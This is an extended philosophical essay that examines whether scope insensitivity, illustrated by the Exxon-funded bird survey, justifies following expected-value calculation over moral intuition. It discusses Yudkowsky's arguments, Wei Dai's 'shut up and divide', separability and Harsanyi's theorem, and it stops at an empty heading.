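# Does Scope Insensitivity Justify Overriding Moral Intuition with Expected-Value Calculation?

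## What is scope insensitivity, and what would it mean to override it?

People show scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, when their feelings, payments or judgements change little or not at all despite a large change in the size of what is at stake. This size, or scope, is usually the number of individuals helped or harmed. In the standard example, from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked three separate groups of Americans what they would pay each year to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The first group offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, the second $78 to save 20,000, and the third $88 to save 200,000.

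Scope insensitivity matters to economists because it affects how they put a price on environmental damage. It also matters to effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. If a hundred thousand deaths seem barely worse to us than a thousand, our intuitions look like a poor guide to decisions on that scale. Many in the movement conclude that explicit arithmetic should guide such decisions instead, a view the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized as "shut up and multiply". Whether that conclusion follows depends on which responses are insensitive and what overriding them would involve.

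### The bird survey

The survey grew out of a legal dispute. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages based on contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a public good with no market price. Exxon funded experiments to test whether the method measures such values accurately. In May and June 1991, the researchers recruited 1,205 shoppers at two malls, one in suburban Atlanta and one in a more rural area to the north.

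Each shopper received one of three questionnaires at random. All three described waterfowl dying in waste-oil holding ponds along the Central Flyway, one of the four main migration routes in the United States, and a proposed federal rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. After a reminder to think about income, expenses and other uses for the money, shoppers wrote down the most that their household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices" for the nets. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds and the corresponding share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent".

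Two features of this design limit what we can conclude from the result. Each shopper saw only one of the numbers, so the comparison is between groups, and nobody said that 200,000 birds were worth about as much as 2,000. The percentages may also have made the numbers seem less different, since shoppers could take all three to mean "a small fraction".

Desvousges and colleagues excluded about 29 per cent of the answers, mostly because the shopper gave no figure or gave zero as a protest against the question, and kept 855. The median offer was $25 in every group. Individual offers varied so widely that the gaps between the averages could easily be chance, and rank tests showed no significant difference between any two groups. In one of the two statistical models, offers were higher in the 200,000-bird group, though only at the weak 10 per cent level. The data are therefore consistent with a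 slight rise with the number of birds, but not with anything near a hundredfold rise. The average offer came to 4 cents a bird in the smallest version and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest.

Desvousges recalled in the 2010 edition that he had expected the survey to pass this test easily. Similarly, in a companion experiment, people offered no more for a programme covering all oil spills than for one covering only spills under 50,000 gallons. Economists still dispute whether such surveys are valid measures of value.

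### How strong the effect is, and what might cause it

Other studies also found scope insensitivity, to varying degrees. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, collected several in which payments rose a little with scope. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, asked online participants to imagine donating towards Christmas gifts for poor children at a kindergarten. The average donation was $39 for 20 children and $75 for 200, but answers varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

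A formula helps to compare such results. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, write the response to N lives at risk as

R = X × N^b

where X is the response to a single life and b measures how fast the response grows. If b is 1, twice as many lives draw twice the response. If b is 0, the number makes no difference. Values in between mean that each additional life adds less than the one before. Dividing the logarithm of the increase in payment by the logarithm of the increase in scope gives a rough value of b for each study:

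| What varied | Scope multiplied by | Average payment multiplied by | Rough value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrating birds saved | 100 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| Annual death risk from chlorinated water | about 600 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Non-fatal road injuries prevented | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| Children receiving gifts | 10 | 1.9 | 0.28 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the goods and methods differ so much. Still, every value is far below 1, and the bird survey, the most cited example, is also the most extreme in the table. Kahneman and colleagues themselves hold that neglect of numbers is neither universal nor absolute, and that people respond somewhat to quantity when it is conspicuous and easy to read as high or low.

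The literature offers three main explanations. Kahneman and colleagues favour "valuation by prototype", in which people form one mental image to represent the whole, such as an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their answer expresses how they feel about that image. Another explanation is that people are buying moral satisfaction, and the amount they will pay for it depends little on the number of birds. A third is diminishing sensitivity, in which each further life makes less of an impression than the last, much as one more candle is hard to notice in a bright room. The bird survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, more than one of which may be correct, and its designers say they did not determine the cause.

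### Aggregation and expected value

A moral intuition is a case or principle seeming right or wrong to someone, without that verdict being the conclusion of an argument. It seems wrong to most people to let a child drown to save a pair of shoes, and it seems so before they have offered any reason. Arithmetic enters ethics by a different route. To compare options that affect many individuals, one can add up the benefits and harms to each of them, which philosophers call aggregation. To compare options whose results are uncertain, one can weight each possible outcome by its probability. The expected value of an option is the sum

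EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value.

Suppose a conservation fund can afford one of two projects. Netting a group of ponds is certain to save 2,000 birds. Lobbying for a national rule has a 5 per cent chance of saving 200,000 birds and otherwise achieves nothing. If each bird saved counts as one unit of value, the netting has an expected value of 2,000 and the lobbying has an expected value of 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000, five times as much. Someone who felt that saving 200,000 birds was hardly more important than saving 2,000 would choose the netting, because it is certain to work and the lobbying would probably waste the money.

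The sum is simple, but it assumes that the 200,000th bird is worth as much as the first, that benefits to different animals can be added up as if they all went to one, and that a 5 per cent chance of a result is worth exactly a twentieth of that result. Expected utility, a related quantity, does not need the first assumption. It is the same sum with outcomes scored on a utility scale, and the score need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved.

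### Feeling, paying and judging

"People are insensitive to scope" can mean that their feelings do not grow with the number at stake, that the amount they pay does not, or that they do not judge a larger rescue to be better. The evidence for these three claims differs in kind and quality.

In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) gave 168 Swedish students 70 crowns each and an appeal on behalf of either one named child or two. Students who read about one child gave 24.5 crowns on average and rated their feelings about donating at 3.5 on a scale from −1 to 5. Those who read about two gave 21.5 crowns and rated their feelings at 3.0. So in this experiment, feeling fell when a second child was added. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) report a related pattern in the brain in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*. However, the evidence that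 feeling falls as the number of victims grows is weaker than the evidence that it fails to rise. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference in effectiveness between appeals about one victim and appeals about many, and Moche and colleagues found no robust decline in donations either.

Payments are an imperfect measure of feelings. The two moved together in the Swedish experiments, but not in another study by Moche and colleagues, which compared a general description of a hospital's work on childhood cancer with a personal letter from the parents of a child with the disease. Readers of the letter reported more distress but were willing to donate less, about $56 on average, compared with $71 for readers of the description.

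The bird survey measured only what people offered to pay, not whether they thought it would be better to save 200,000 birds than 2,000. A shopper who offered $80 for either could still have thought that saving more was clearly better. Dickert and colleagues tested such judgements in a small but useful study. They showed 41 participants several ways of allocating food aid in a village, and most favoured increasing aid in direct proportion to the number in need. The same people then chose between a project that would feed 102 of 115 people at risk of starvation and one that would feed 105 of 247. Most picked the first, which helps fewer people but a larger share of those at risk. The projects differed by only three people and the sample was small, so I would not rely on the size of the effect.

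 What it does show is that a person can endorse proportionality as a principle and depart from it in a case.

Overriding means something different for each of these responses. Overriding a feeling means acting without waiting for it, so a fund manager can back the larger rescue while feeling no more about it than about the smaller one. Overriding a payment means giving a different sum from the one that first came to mind. Overriding a judgement is harder, because the person must accept that one option is better while it still seems worse. The conservation fund's case is of this last kind if its director still thinks the nets are the right choice after seeing the figures.

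### Three claims that often run together

The *Scope neglect* page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, defines scope neglect as a "cognitive bias", so anyone who shows the effect has by definition made a mistake. Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* moves in a few paragraphs from survey results to the moral that an effective altruist has to think with the part of the brain that handles the zeroes on paper. Three claims appear close together here: that people's responses are insensitive to scope, that this insensitivity is an error, and that explicit calculation should decide instead. The third claim is stronger than saying that people should consult a calculation, because it means following the calculation even when a considered intuition still disagrees with it.

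The claim about responses is empirical, and psychologists have largely established it for feelings and payments. The following sections examine whether this insensitivity shows that moral intuition is in error and, if so, whether that error justifies overriding intuition with expected-value calculation.

Calling these responses errors requires a standard that they fail to meet. Dickert and colleagues derive one from the equal value of lives, which gives b = 1 if each additional life costs the same to save as the one before. They add that the right standard depends largely on one's philosophical viewpoint. Someone concerned with the survival of a whole community could hold that once losses threaten the group, each further death matters more than the one before. A standard may also fit some responses but not others. If lives have equal value, saving more of them may well be a better outcome,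 but it takes a further argument to show that a household's budget or a person's grief should grow at the same rate.

Replacing intuition with calculation requires a reason to prefer calculation to other remedies. Moche and colleagues found that donors became more sensitive to numbers if they first stated what they would give for a small unit of one or five children. The average amount then rose from $63 for 20 children to $204 for 200. This increase was still well short of proportional, with b at about 0.5, but donors did not have to use a formula. Dickert and colleagues also mention rules that trigger action automatically once a set number of lives is at risk. Calculation can also mislead if its inputs are wrong. If the lobbying campaign's true chance of success is 0.5 per cent rather than 5 per cent, its expected value drops from 10,000 birds to 1,000, and the director who preferred the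 nets was right.

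## How does the argument for "shut up and multiply" go?

Yudkowsky's argument is spread across several blog posts from 2007 and 2008. *Feeling Moral*, the book version of one of the 2008 posts, contains the slogan and opens with a choice between two rescues. One saves 400 lives for certain. The other has a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky says that most people choose the certain rescue, and he thinks this is foolish because the other saves an expected 450 lives (0.9 × 500).

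He then describes the same options in terms of deaths. If 500 people are in danger, the certain rescue means that 100 will die. The gamble means a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 10 per cent chance that all 500 do. He says most people now take the gamble. He cites no study for what most people choose in either version, though Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this kind of reversal in a well-known 1981 experiment.

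Anyone who switches with the wording has gone wrong somewhere, but the switch does not show where. A person who took the certain rescue under both descriptions would be as consistent as one who gambled both times. To get from unreliable first impressions to multiplication, Yudkowsky needs further premises. His essays supply them, although the numbering here is not his:

1. People's immediate responses to a rescue depend heavily on its wording and on whom they picture, and very little on the number of lives.
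2. Such responses are therefore no guide to how much the lives are worth.
3. It is better to save more lives than fewer.
4. The value of saving one life does not depend on how many other people exist or are safe.
5. A chance of saving lives is worth its probability times the value of saving them for certain.
6. Enough small harms, spread over enough people, can outweigh any single grave harm.
7. When lives are at stake, the outcome matters more than the chooser's feelings or the manner of reaching it.

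The conclusion is that when lives are at stake, one should choose the option with the highest expected value, even if another option still feels right.

### One sick child and eight

The bird survey is part of the evidence for premise 1. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses what he calls the worst case he has heard of, relying on a summary by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Two Israeli psychologists asked people to contribute to a costly treatment, either for a group of eight sick children or for one child from the group. The sum needed was the same in both cases, but people gave far more for the single child.

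Yudkowsky thinks it far more likely that these donors did not multiply than that their donations show what the rescues are worth. If they did, each of the eight children's recoveries would have to lose value because the other seven recover too. But the world contains more than a billion other children whichever appeal the donor reads. If the existence of other children lowered a child's value so steeply, the one child's recovery would already be worth almost nothing. He argues instead that donors respond to feeling, and that one child is easier to focus on and arouses more of it than eight. He explains other results in the same way, such as equal payments for saving 5,000 lives and 50,000.

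Later researchers have had trouble reproducing single-victim effects, but premise 1 does not depend on this one study. The step to premise 2 is less secure, because donors may give more to one rescue without judging it better. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different doubt in *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity* (2009). The brain has little trouble multiplying by eight in other settings, and people start neglecting numbers with as few as two victims. This seems to him more like an adaptation similar to boredom than a failed calculation, and we don't call it an error to enjoy a film less at the hundredth viewing. If he is right, the donors' feelings are still a poor guide to value, but only because they were never estimates of it.

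### From preferring more to adding up

Yudkowsky derives the arithmetic from the preference for saving more lives. Suppose a donor has $100. She can fund one effort that saves 50,000 people, or give $20 to each of five efforts that save 5,000 apiece. The single effort saves twice as many people as the five combined. If saving 5,000 lives moves her about as much as saving 50,000, she will be drawn to the five and bring about a result she herself considers worse.

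The same can happen to a donor who responds to numbers, but less than proportionally. Say she scores each rescue by the square root of the number saved. A rescue of 5,000 scores about 71 and a rescue of 50,000 about 224, so she prefers five small rescues, which score 354 in total, to the large one, even though they save half as many people. She could avoid this mistake by scoring the total saved across all the rescues, but then the amount that saving any one group adds to the score would depend on how many people are already safe.

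Premise 4 rules out that dependence. Yudkowsky says that the choice to save a life here should not turn on how many lives exist on the far side of the planet or the universe: three lives are 1 + 1 + 1, whatever one adds to both sides of the equation. Write V(N) for the value of saving N lives. If each further life always adds the same amount v, then

V(N + 1) − V(N) = v for every N, and so V(N) = N × v.

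Value then rises in proportion to the number saved. Preferring to save more rather than fewer does not by itself imply this, because value could instead rise with the square root of the number saved. Philosophers disagree about whether consistency requires proportionality.

To justify multiplying by probabilities, Yudkowsky appeals to proofs that people who handle uncertainty in any other way can be exploited. A bookmaker could sell them a set of bets that together guarantee a loss (a "Dutch book"), or lead them through a series of trades, each of which they welcome, that returns them to where they started with less money (a "money pump"). These arguments support weighting utilities by probabilities, but they don't establish how utility depends on the number of lives.

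That gap affects even the opening example. Suppose utility rises as N^b, the formula that Dickert and colleagues use for responses to lives at risk. The gamble on saving 500 then has higher expected utility than saving 400 for certain only if b is above about 0.47. Payments in the studies compared earlier rose much more slowly, with b between 0.02 and 0.28. Someone whose utilities followed those payments would maximize expected utility by taking the certain rescue. To call that choice foolish, Yudkowsky needs premise 4, the claim in his brackets that lives saved do not diminish in marginal utility.

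### Hiccups, sharks and dust specks

So far the argument has weighed lives against lives. Comparing deaths with lesser harms requires premise 6, which Yudkowsky chose absurd cases to isolate. *Feeling Moral* presents a choice between preventing one hiccup for each of a googolplex people and preventing sharks from slowly tearing one person apart. (A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol.) He argues that if a hiccup is bad at all, some number of hiccups must be as bad as the shark attack.

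The more famous version is *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007). The choice is between 50 years of torture for one person and a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion layers high. The specks have no further effects, such as car crashes. Yudkowsky chose the torture, though most of those who answered chose the specks.

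He defends that answer with a chain of comparisons. Torturing one person for fifty years seems less bad than torturing a googol people for fifty years minus one second each. The comparison repeats, each time with a slightly milder harm and a googol times as many victims, until the harm is only a dust speck. Anyone who agrees at every step but still prefers the specks to the fifty years of torture has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compares such people to a driver who goes from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose.

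He also argues against giving grave harms absolute priority over small ones. Nearly every act slightly changes somebody's risk of death. If lives had absolute priority, we would have to base every decision on those tiny risks and ignore smaller goods. Yet people who insist that no sum of money is worth a life will drive an extra mile to save $10. This is a good objection to absolute priority, but it does not apply to the view that a grave harm to one person can outweigh small harms to others because no one person suffers all the small harms together.

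Critics still often cite the verdict on dust specks against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes Yudkowsky's side and quotes the critic Émile Torres, who had used the example against him. Rejecting premise 6 weakens the case for arithmetic less than this dispute might suggest. Someone can refuse to add up specks and still gamble on saving the 500, because every harm in that case is a death.

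### Which intuitions the slogan is aimed at

Yudkowsky's argument for "shut up and multiply" relies on intuition, although the slogan sounds like a rejection of it. When a critic, Paul Gowder, accused him of relying on intuitions of his own, Yudkowsky agreed that there is nothing else to argue from. He describes morality as a project of "renormalizing intuition". People have intuitions about particular cases, about general principles, and about what to do when these conflict. He thinks someone who discarded all of them would have no values left, while someone who kept every reaction to particular cases and refused to build on the more reflective intuitions would have inconsistent preferences.

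He also distinguishes goals from the means of reaching them. He thinks intuitions about goals are arguable, but intuitions about means, especially about quantities and probabilities, are "frankly messed up". The value of a single thing can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, he cares who composed a piece of music as well as how it sounds. But he thinks multiplying that value by quantities and probabilities should be simple. Even so, he denies that virtuous action always amounts to maximizing expected utility, and he is unwilling to follow his own arithmetic in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises an enormous benefit that is very unlikely to materialize.

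On this account, multiplication is authoritative because it survives reflection, and other judgements can be authoritative for the same reason. A reader who follows the chain from torture to dust specks, sees that their preferences are circular, and on reflection rejects one of the steps is using Yudkowsky's own method. Studies of quick donations to sick children give little reason to dismiss a judgement reached through such reflection.

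### How the argument reached effective altruism

Two philosophers had made related arguments before Yudkowsky. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, we ought also to give up comparable comforts to save children far away. His case compares one child with another, so it concerns distance more than number. Peter Unger came closer to Yudkowsky's theme in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). He attributed the intuition that it is acceptable not to donate to distortions such as "futility thinking", in which helping a few people feels pointless because the remaining need seems so vast.

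Yudkowsky added the psychology of numbers. His *Scope Insensitivity* (2007) used the phrase "effective altruist" several years before a movement took that name. *Feeling Moral* contrasts raising $700,000 for one bone marrow transplant with spending the same money on mosquito nets, which would prevent about 200 children from dying of malaria at $3,500 a child. *One Life Against the World* (2007) goes beyond ranking the options. According to a summary on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, its moral is that the duty to save lives does not end with the first life saved, and that saving one life when you could have saved two is as bad as murder.

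Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the argument to a wider audience in *On caring*, posted to the EA Forum in October 2014. He writes that his internal "care-o-meter" goes no higher than about 150 people. His main character, a student named Daniel, meets a fundraiser after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Daniel imagines finding one oiled bird on the beach and decides that saving it would be worth three minutes of his time or $3. He then multiplies by the thousands of birds in the oil and is horrified to find that saving them all would be worth at least $50,000 or two months of hard work to him.

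Daniel does not give the $50,000. The same multiplication applied to poverty, disease and the future of humanity yields far larger amounts, so he can no longer justify even the $3 for the bird. He now has to compare all charities instead of judging one. Soares insists that he is not preaching, and a reply on LessWrong, *on on caring*, shows how a reader can decline to follow him. Its author agrees that reducing suffering is worthwhile, but finds it odd to put this above every other goal, such as learning mathematics or writing novels, and is content to give sporadically. This challenges premise 7, at least as a rule for a whole life, but does not dispute the arithmetic.

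### "Shut up and divide?"

In his calculation, Daniel trusts his response to one bird and corrects his response to thousands. Wei Dai asked in 2010 why the correction should run in that direction. He had noticed that he wasn't absorbed, as other LessWrong readers were, by the trial of Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder. Like Yudkowsky, he saw a mismatch between concern for one person and concern for humanity, but he resolved it the other way. Because his concern for humanity was limited, he concluded that it made no sense to care much about a random individual.

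Someone who would pay $3 to save one bird and $88 to save 200,000 can make her payments proportional in two ways. She can multiply, and pay $600,000 for all the birds, or she can keep the $88 and divide, which leaves less than a twentieth of a cent for each bird. Both are consistent. In *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022), Dai suggested that the same point could also be used against Singer's drowning child argument. He thinks the apparent symmetry should leave us uncertain, and he does not recommend dividing.

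Commenters on the 2022 post offered several ways to break it. One argued that our sense of caring evolved in groups of at most a few hundred people, so we should trust it at that scale and extend it to larger ones. Dai answered that those groups also affected neighbouring tribes, whom people evolved to care about much less. Another commenter then asked why we should scale up compassion but not contempt for outsiders. Someone else proposed "levelling up", arguing that we care most about the people we know best because we can see what is valuable in them, and that strangers presumably have similar qualities we have not seen. Dai replied that most differences in caring follow relationships instead, as when fathers care about their own children without having met them. The commenter fairly responded that the argument generalizes from reasons for caring and does not predict how emotions behave.

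A third answer appeals to what people want to want. The writer who gives it often does not want to help strangers but wishes he did, and he has no matching wish to care less. Dai tested a related claim by imagining a machine that could make people's emotions multiply, make them divide, or leave them unchanged. He doubted that most people would choose to multiply. The commenter he was debating thought that most would leave their emotions alone out of fear of the machine, but that practically nobody would choose to divide. This seems right, and it breaks the symmetry for anyone who wishes to care more, but it gives people without that wish no reason to multiply.

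Yudkowsky can give his own reply, because he denies that feelings set the value of a life. If a life's value is its value to the person living it, the life isn't worth less when a donor cares less about it. But this makes the value of lives a premise rather than something derived from Daniel's feelings about a bird.

Dividing also leaves the ranking of the rescues unchanged. A donor who values each bird at a twentieth of a cent still values 200,000 birds a hundred times as much as 2,000, and someone who cares very little about each stranger should still prefer saving an expected 450 lives to saving 400. Multiplying and dividing differ in how much of one's own money, time and comfort to give up for any rescue. Dai's challenge is therefore serious for Soares and Singer, who ask how much we should give, but matters little to the director of a fund whose budget is already fixed.

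### What the psychology contributes

Only premise 1, that responses depend more on wording and focus than on numbers, is a finding of psychology. Premise 2 builds on it with a claim about evidence, that we cannot use a response that barely changes with the number of lives to judge what that number of lives is worth. The rest of the argument is ethics, with some decision theory about how to treat probabilities, and no survey could establish it. Few people would dispute that saving more lives is better, other things equal. Most of the controversy is about whether each life adds the same value regardless of the others, whether small harms to many can outweigh a grave harm to one, and how much outcomes should determine a person's choices.

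These ethical premises would need the same defence even if people's feelings rose in proportion to the number of victims, and someone who already accepts them does not need the bird survey. The psychology can weaken one objection, that multiplying must be wrong because it feels wrong, but only to the extent that the feeling comes from a failure to take in the numbers. That is harder to show when a person has looked at the numbers, thought the case through and still objects.

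## Does consistency require value to rise in proportion to lives saved?

The donor who preferred five rescues of 5,000 people to one rescue of 50,000 went wrong by taking the square root of each rescue separately. The square root of the total gives her the right ranking:

| | Five rescues of 5,000 | One rescue of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People saved | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Square root of each rescue, added up | 354 | 224 |
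| Square root of the total | 158 | 224 |

Adding up separate scores goes wrong because the result depends on what counts as one rescue. If the large project worked through ten clinics, each saving 5,000 people, and she scored each clinic separately, the same 50,000 lives would score 707 instead of 224. Only a proportional rule gives the same total however she divides the work. If V(a + b) = V(a) + V(b) for any two groups, then V(N) must equal N × V(1).

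Scoring the total number of lives saved avoids this problem, even if value doesn't rise in proportion to that number. Any rule whose score always rises with the total ranks 50,000 lives above 25,000, even if the score has a ceiling. For example, N / (N + 1,000) never reaches 1, but it gives 0.98 for the large rescue and 0.96 for the five small ones combined. As long as lives are all that matters and nothing is uncertain, such rules rank options exactly as counting lives does. So consistency rules out scope insensitivity when each act is scored separately, but it allows the value of the total to level off.

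### Separability and the ancient Egyptians

Valuing lives on a curve makes a practical difference when lives compete with something else. Suppose a fund can either rescue 100 people or restore a lake, and its director values the lake at one point and lives at the square root of the total saved. If nobody else has been saved, the rescue adds 10 points, far more than the lake. If 10,000 others have already been saved, it adds only about half a point (√10,100 − √10,000), so the director would choose the lake. Yet the 100 people face the same danger and have just as much to lose in both cases.

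Ruling this out requires separability, the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on people unaffected by the choice. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) formally defines it as the condition that, for any populations X, Y and Z, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y.

Separability and impartiality together lead to proportionality. Suppose that saving Ann's life is exactly as good as preventing three people from going blind. Separability means this holds whatever happens to everyone else, and impartiality means it also holds for Ben and another three people. Saving Ann and Ben is therefore as good as preventing six cases of blindness, and saving N people is as good as preventing 3N cases. The argument assumes that such an exchange rate exists, which not everyone accepts.

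Wilkinson cites a more general result in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. If only people's welfare matters, then separability, impartiality and a few weak conditions imply that the value of an outcome is a sum with one term for each person. The terms need not be equal. Prioritarianism, for instance, has this additive form but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Saving ten people is therefore ten times as good as saving one when all of them have the same amount at stake.

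Separability is close to Yudkowsky's premise that a life is worth the same however many others exist or are safe, so it needs independent support. The best-known argument for it is the "Egyptology" objection to theories that lack it, which Wilkinson traces to Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit in the 1980s. The objection's usual target is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose a couple could have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 5. If everyone else's average is 4, having the child makes the world better. If the ancient Egyptians lived so well that the average is 6, having the child makes the world worse. It seems absurd that whether the couple should have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

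The same objection applies to the director's square root. If an official in ancient Egypt saved 10,000 people from famine by opening a granary, the director's total is already high, so rescuing 100 people today is worth less than the lake.

A defender of the curve could leave out the past and count only people whom present choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can put people with identical values in conflict. In their example, two agents each want to maximize average welfare in their own future. Agent A first adds either a person with welfare 0, who will be gone before agent B chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who will live alongside whoever B adds. B then adds either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

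If A picks the person at 0, B ignores that person and adds the one at 6, so the average from A's point of view is 3. If A picks the person at −1, B does better by adding the three at 5, and the average is 3.5. A therefore chooses the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome, since that gives an average of 3.75 for A and 5 for B.

The Egyptology objection is strong against letting remote strangers affect the value of a rescue, but weaker against egalitarian theories. Whether a benefit reduces inequality depends on how well off other people are, and it isn't absurd for a health minister to consider that when the others are citizens of the same country. Someone can therefore reject full separability without accepting that the welfare of ancient Egyptians affects the value of a rescue today.

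### Large backgrounds straighten the curve

Rejecting separability may make less practical difference than it seems to. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many non-additive theories agree more and more closely with additive ones as the "background population" (the people and animals whose welfare is the same whatever we choose) grows. Average utilitarianism comes to value each additional person by how far their welfare exceeds the background average, and so do theories on which extra people add less and less value, up to a limit. Several egalitarian theories come to resemble prioritarianism.

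This is because a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Suppose the director applies her square root to all human life ever lived, counting one unit for each of the roughly 10^11 people born so far and one for each person she saves. Saving 5,000 people then adds 0.0079 points, and saving 50,000 adds 0.079. The second figure is ten times the first to within one part in a million, so the ratio is almost exactly what she would get by simply counting lives.

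Tarsney and Thomas think the real background is far larger than 10^11, because it includes animals. They cautiously assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals are alive at any time and that 10 per cent die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that gives more than 6 × 10^17 mammals. Weighting each animal by lifespan and number of cortical neurons cuts this to about 10^13, still a thousand times the present human population.

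They illustrate the effect with the risk of human extinction. In their example, 10^10 people are alive now with an average welfare of 1, and 10^17 future people with an average welfare of 2 will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe with a 50 per cent chance of happening. They calculate how much of the present generation's average welfare an average utilitarian should give up for a small reduction in the risk. With no background population, the rate is about 2 units of welfare for each unit of probability. With 10^13 background people at welfare 0 it is about 4,000, and with 10^20 it is about 20 million, the same as on the matching additive theory. At that last rate, cutting the risk by one in 20 million is worth the present generation's entire welfare.

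Some theories do not converge in this way. One ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight given to the next-worse-off person. With a large background population, it favours tiny benefits to the worse off over enormous benefits to people only slightly better off. The background size needed for convergence also depends on the theory and the choice, and some theories have no general threshold.

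Still, this result creates a problem for anyone who thinks each additional life saved adds less value. If they count only the lives saved in the current rescue, they repeat the donor's mistake. If they count everyone who has ever lived, the value of a rescue is almost proportional to the number of lives it saves. They need to count some group in between, such as everyone a donor saves over a lifetime or the population of one country, and justify that choice.

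### Utility and risk

Even if saving 500 people is exactly 500 times as good as saving one, it does not follow that a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 is better than saving 400 for certain. As Wilkinson points out, expected utility theory lets utility be any increasing function of value. A cube-root utility function, for example, satisfies all the axioms and gives the certain rescue an expected utility of 7.4, compared with 7.1 for the gamble.

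But this calculation applies the curve to a single rescue. If we also include the 10^11 people of the past under the cube root, the curve is again almost straight, and the gamble is better because it saves 450 people on average. To prefer the certain rescue on these grounds, a person must be averse to risk in the difference she makes, not only in how well the world goes.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this kind of risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between two interventions. The safe one saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, with equal probability, and the risks are linked so that if both men choose it, exactly one will succeed.

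Suppose the harm is as bad as losing half a life, and each man scores his own contribution as its square root. The safe intervention scores 1.22 (√1.5) and the risky one scores 1 (half of √4), so both men choose the safe one. Together they achieve the equivalent of saving three lives, but they would have saved four for certain if both had taken the risk.

Yudkowsky's choice has a similar structure if many people face it. Suppose 100 rescue teams each choose between saving 400 people for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500. If all take the certain option, they save 40,000. If all gamble and their risks are independent, they save 45,000 on average, and the chance that they save fewer than 40,000 is below one in a thousand. A team that takes the certain option guarantees its own result but lowers the expected total. This argument does not apply if a single storm will decide whether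 all 100 gambles succeed, or if the choice is a one-off.

### What the people in danger would choose

Another argument for the gamble is based on what the people who need rescuing would want, and it applies even to a single choice. Suppose that if the rescuer takes the certain option, a lottery will decide which 400 of the 500 survive. Each person then has an 80 per cent chance of living, compared with 90 per cent under the gamble. If they each care only about surviving, all 500 would want the rescuer to gamble.

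The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a starker version in *On expected utility, part 2*. A thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one at random or take a 1 per cent chance of saving them all. The gamble makes each person ten times as likely to live. Carlsmith doubts that a rescuer who turns it down can still claim to be "helping people".

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that moral utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities under three assumptions. Each individual's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, the moral ranking of options satisfies them too, and the moral ranking is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. If the ranking is also impartial, the weights are equal.

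The case of the 500 shows why this leaves no room for a curve. Let u(N) be the moral utility of saving N of them. Compare saving N people picked by lottery with an N/500 chance of saving all 500. Each person has the same chance of surviving either way, so everyone is indifferent, and therefore

u(N) = (N/500) × u(500) + (1 − N/500) × u(0).

Value here rises linearly with the number of lives saved. Saving 400 of 500 people, chosen by lottery, is exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of saving all 500, so a 90 per cent chance of saving all 500 must be better than saving 400.

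Carlsmith reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, which also applies to Yudkowsky's case. We can model the gamble as a draw from an urn of ten numbered balls, where all 500 people are saved unless ball 10 comes up. It makes no difference to Bob, one of the 500, whether he dies on ball 10 or on ball 3, since both are equally likely. We can therefore change people's unlucky balls, one person at a time, until exactly 50 people die whichever ball is drawn. The gamble then saves 450 people for certain, which is plainly better than saving 400.

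Both arguments rest on the assumption that it doesn't matter whether people die together or separately. Someone who thinks it especially bad for all 500 to die at once will not accept that moving Bob's unlucky ball changes nothing, because the move also changes how many others die with him. They will also reject Harsanyi's assumption that two options are morally equal whenever every individual is indifferent between them.

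### When the victims are already known

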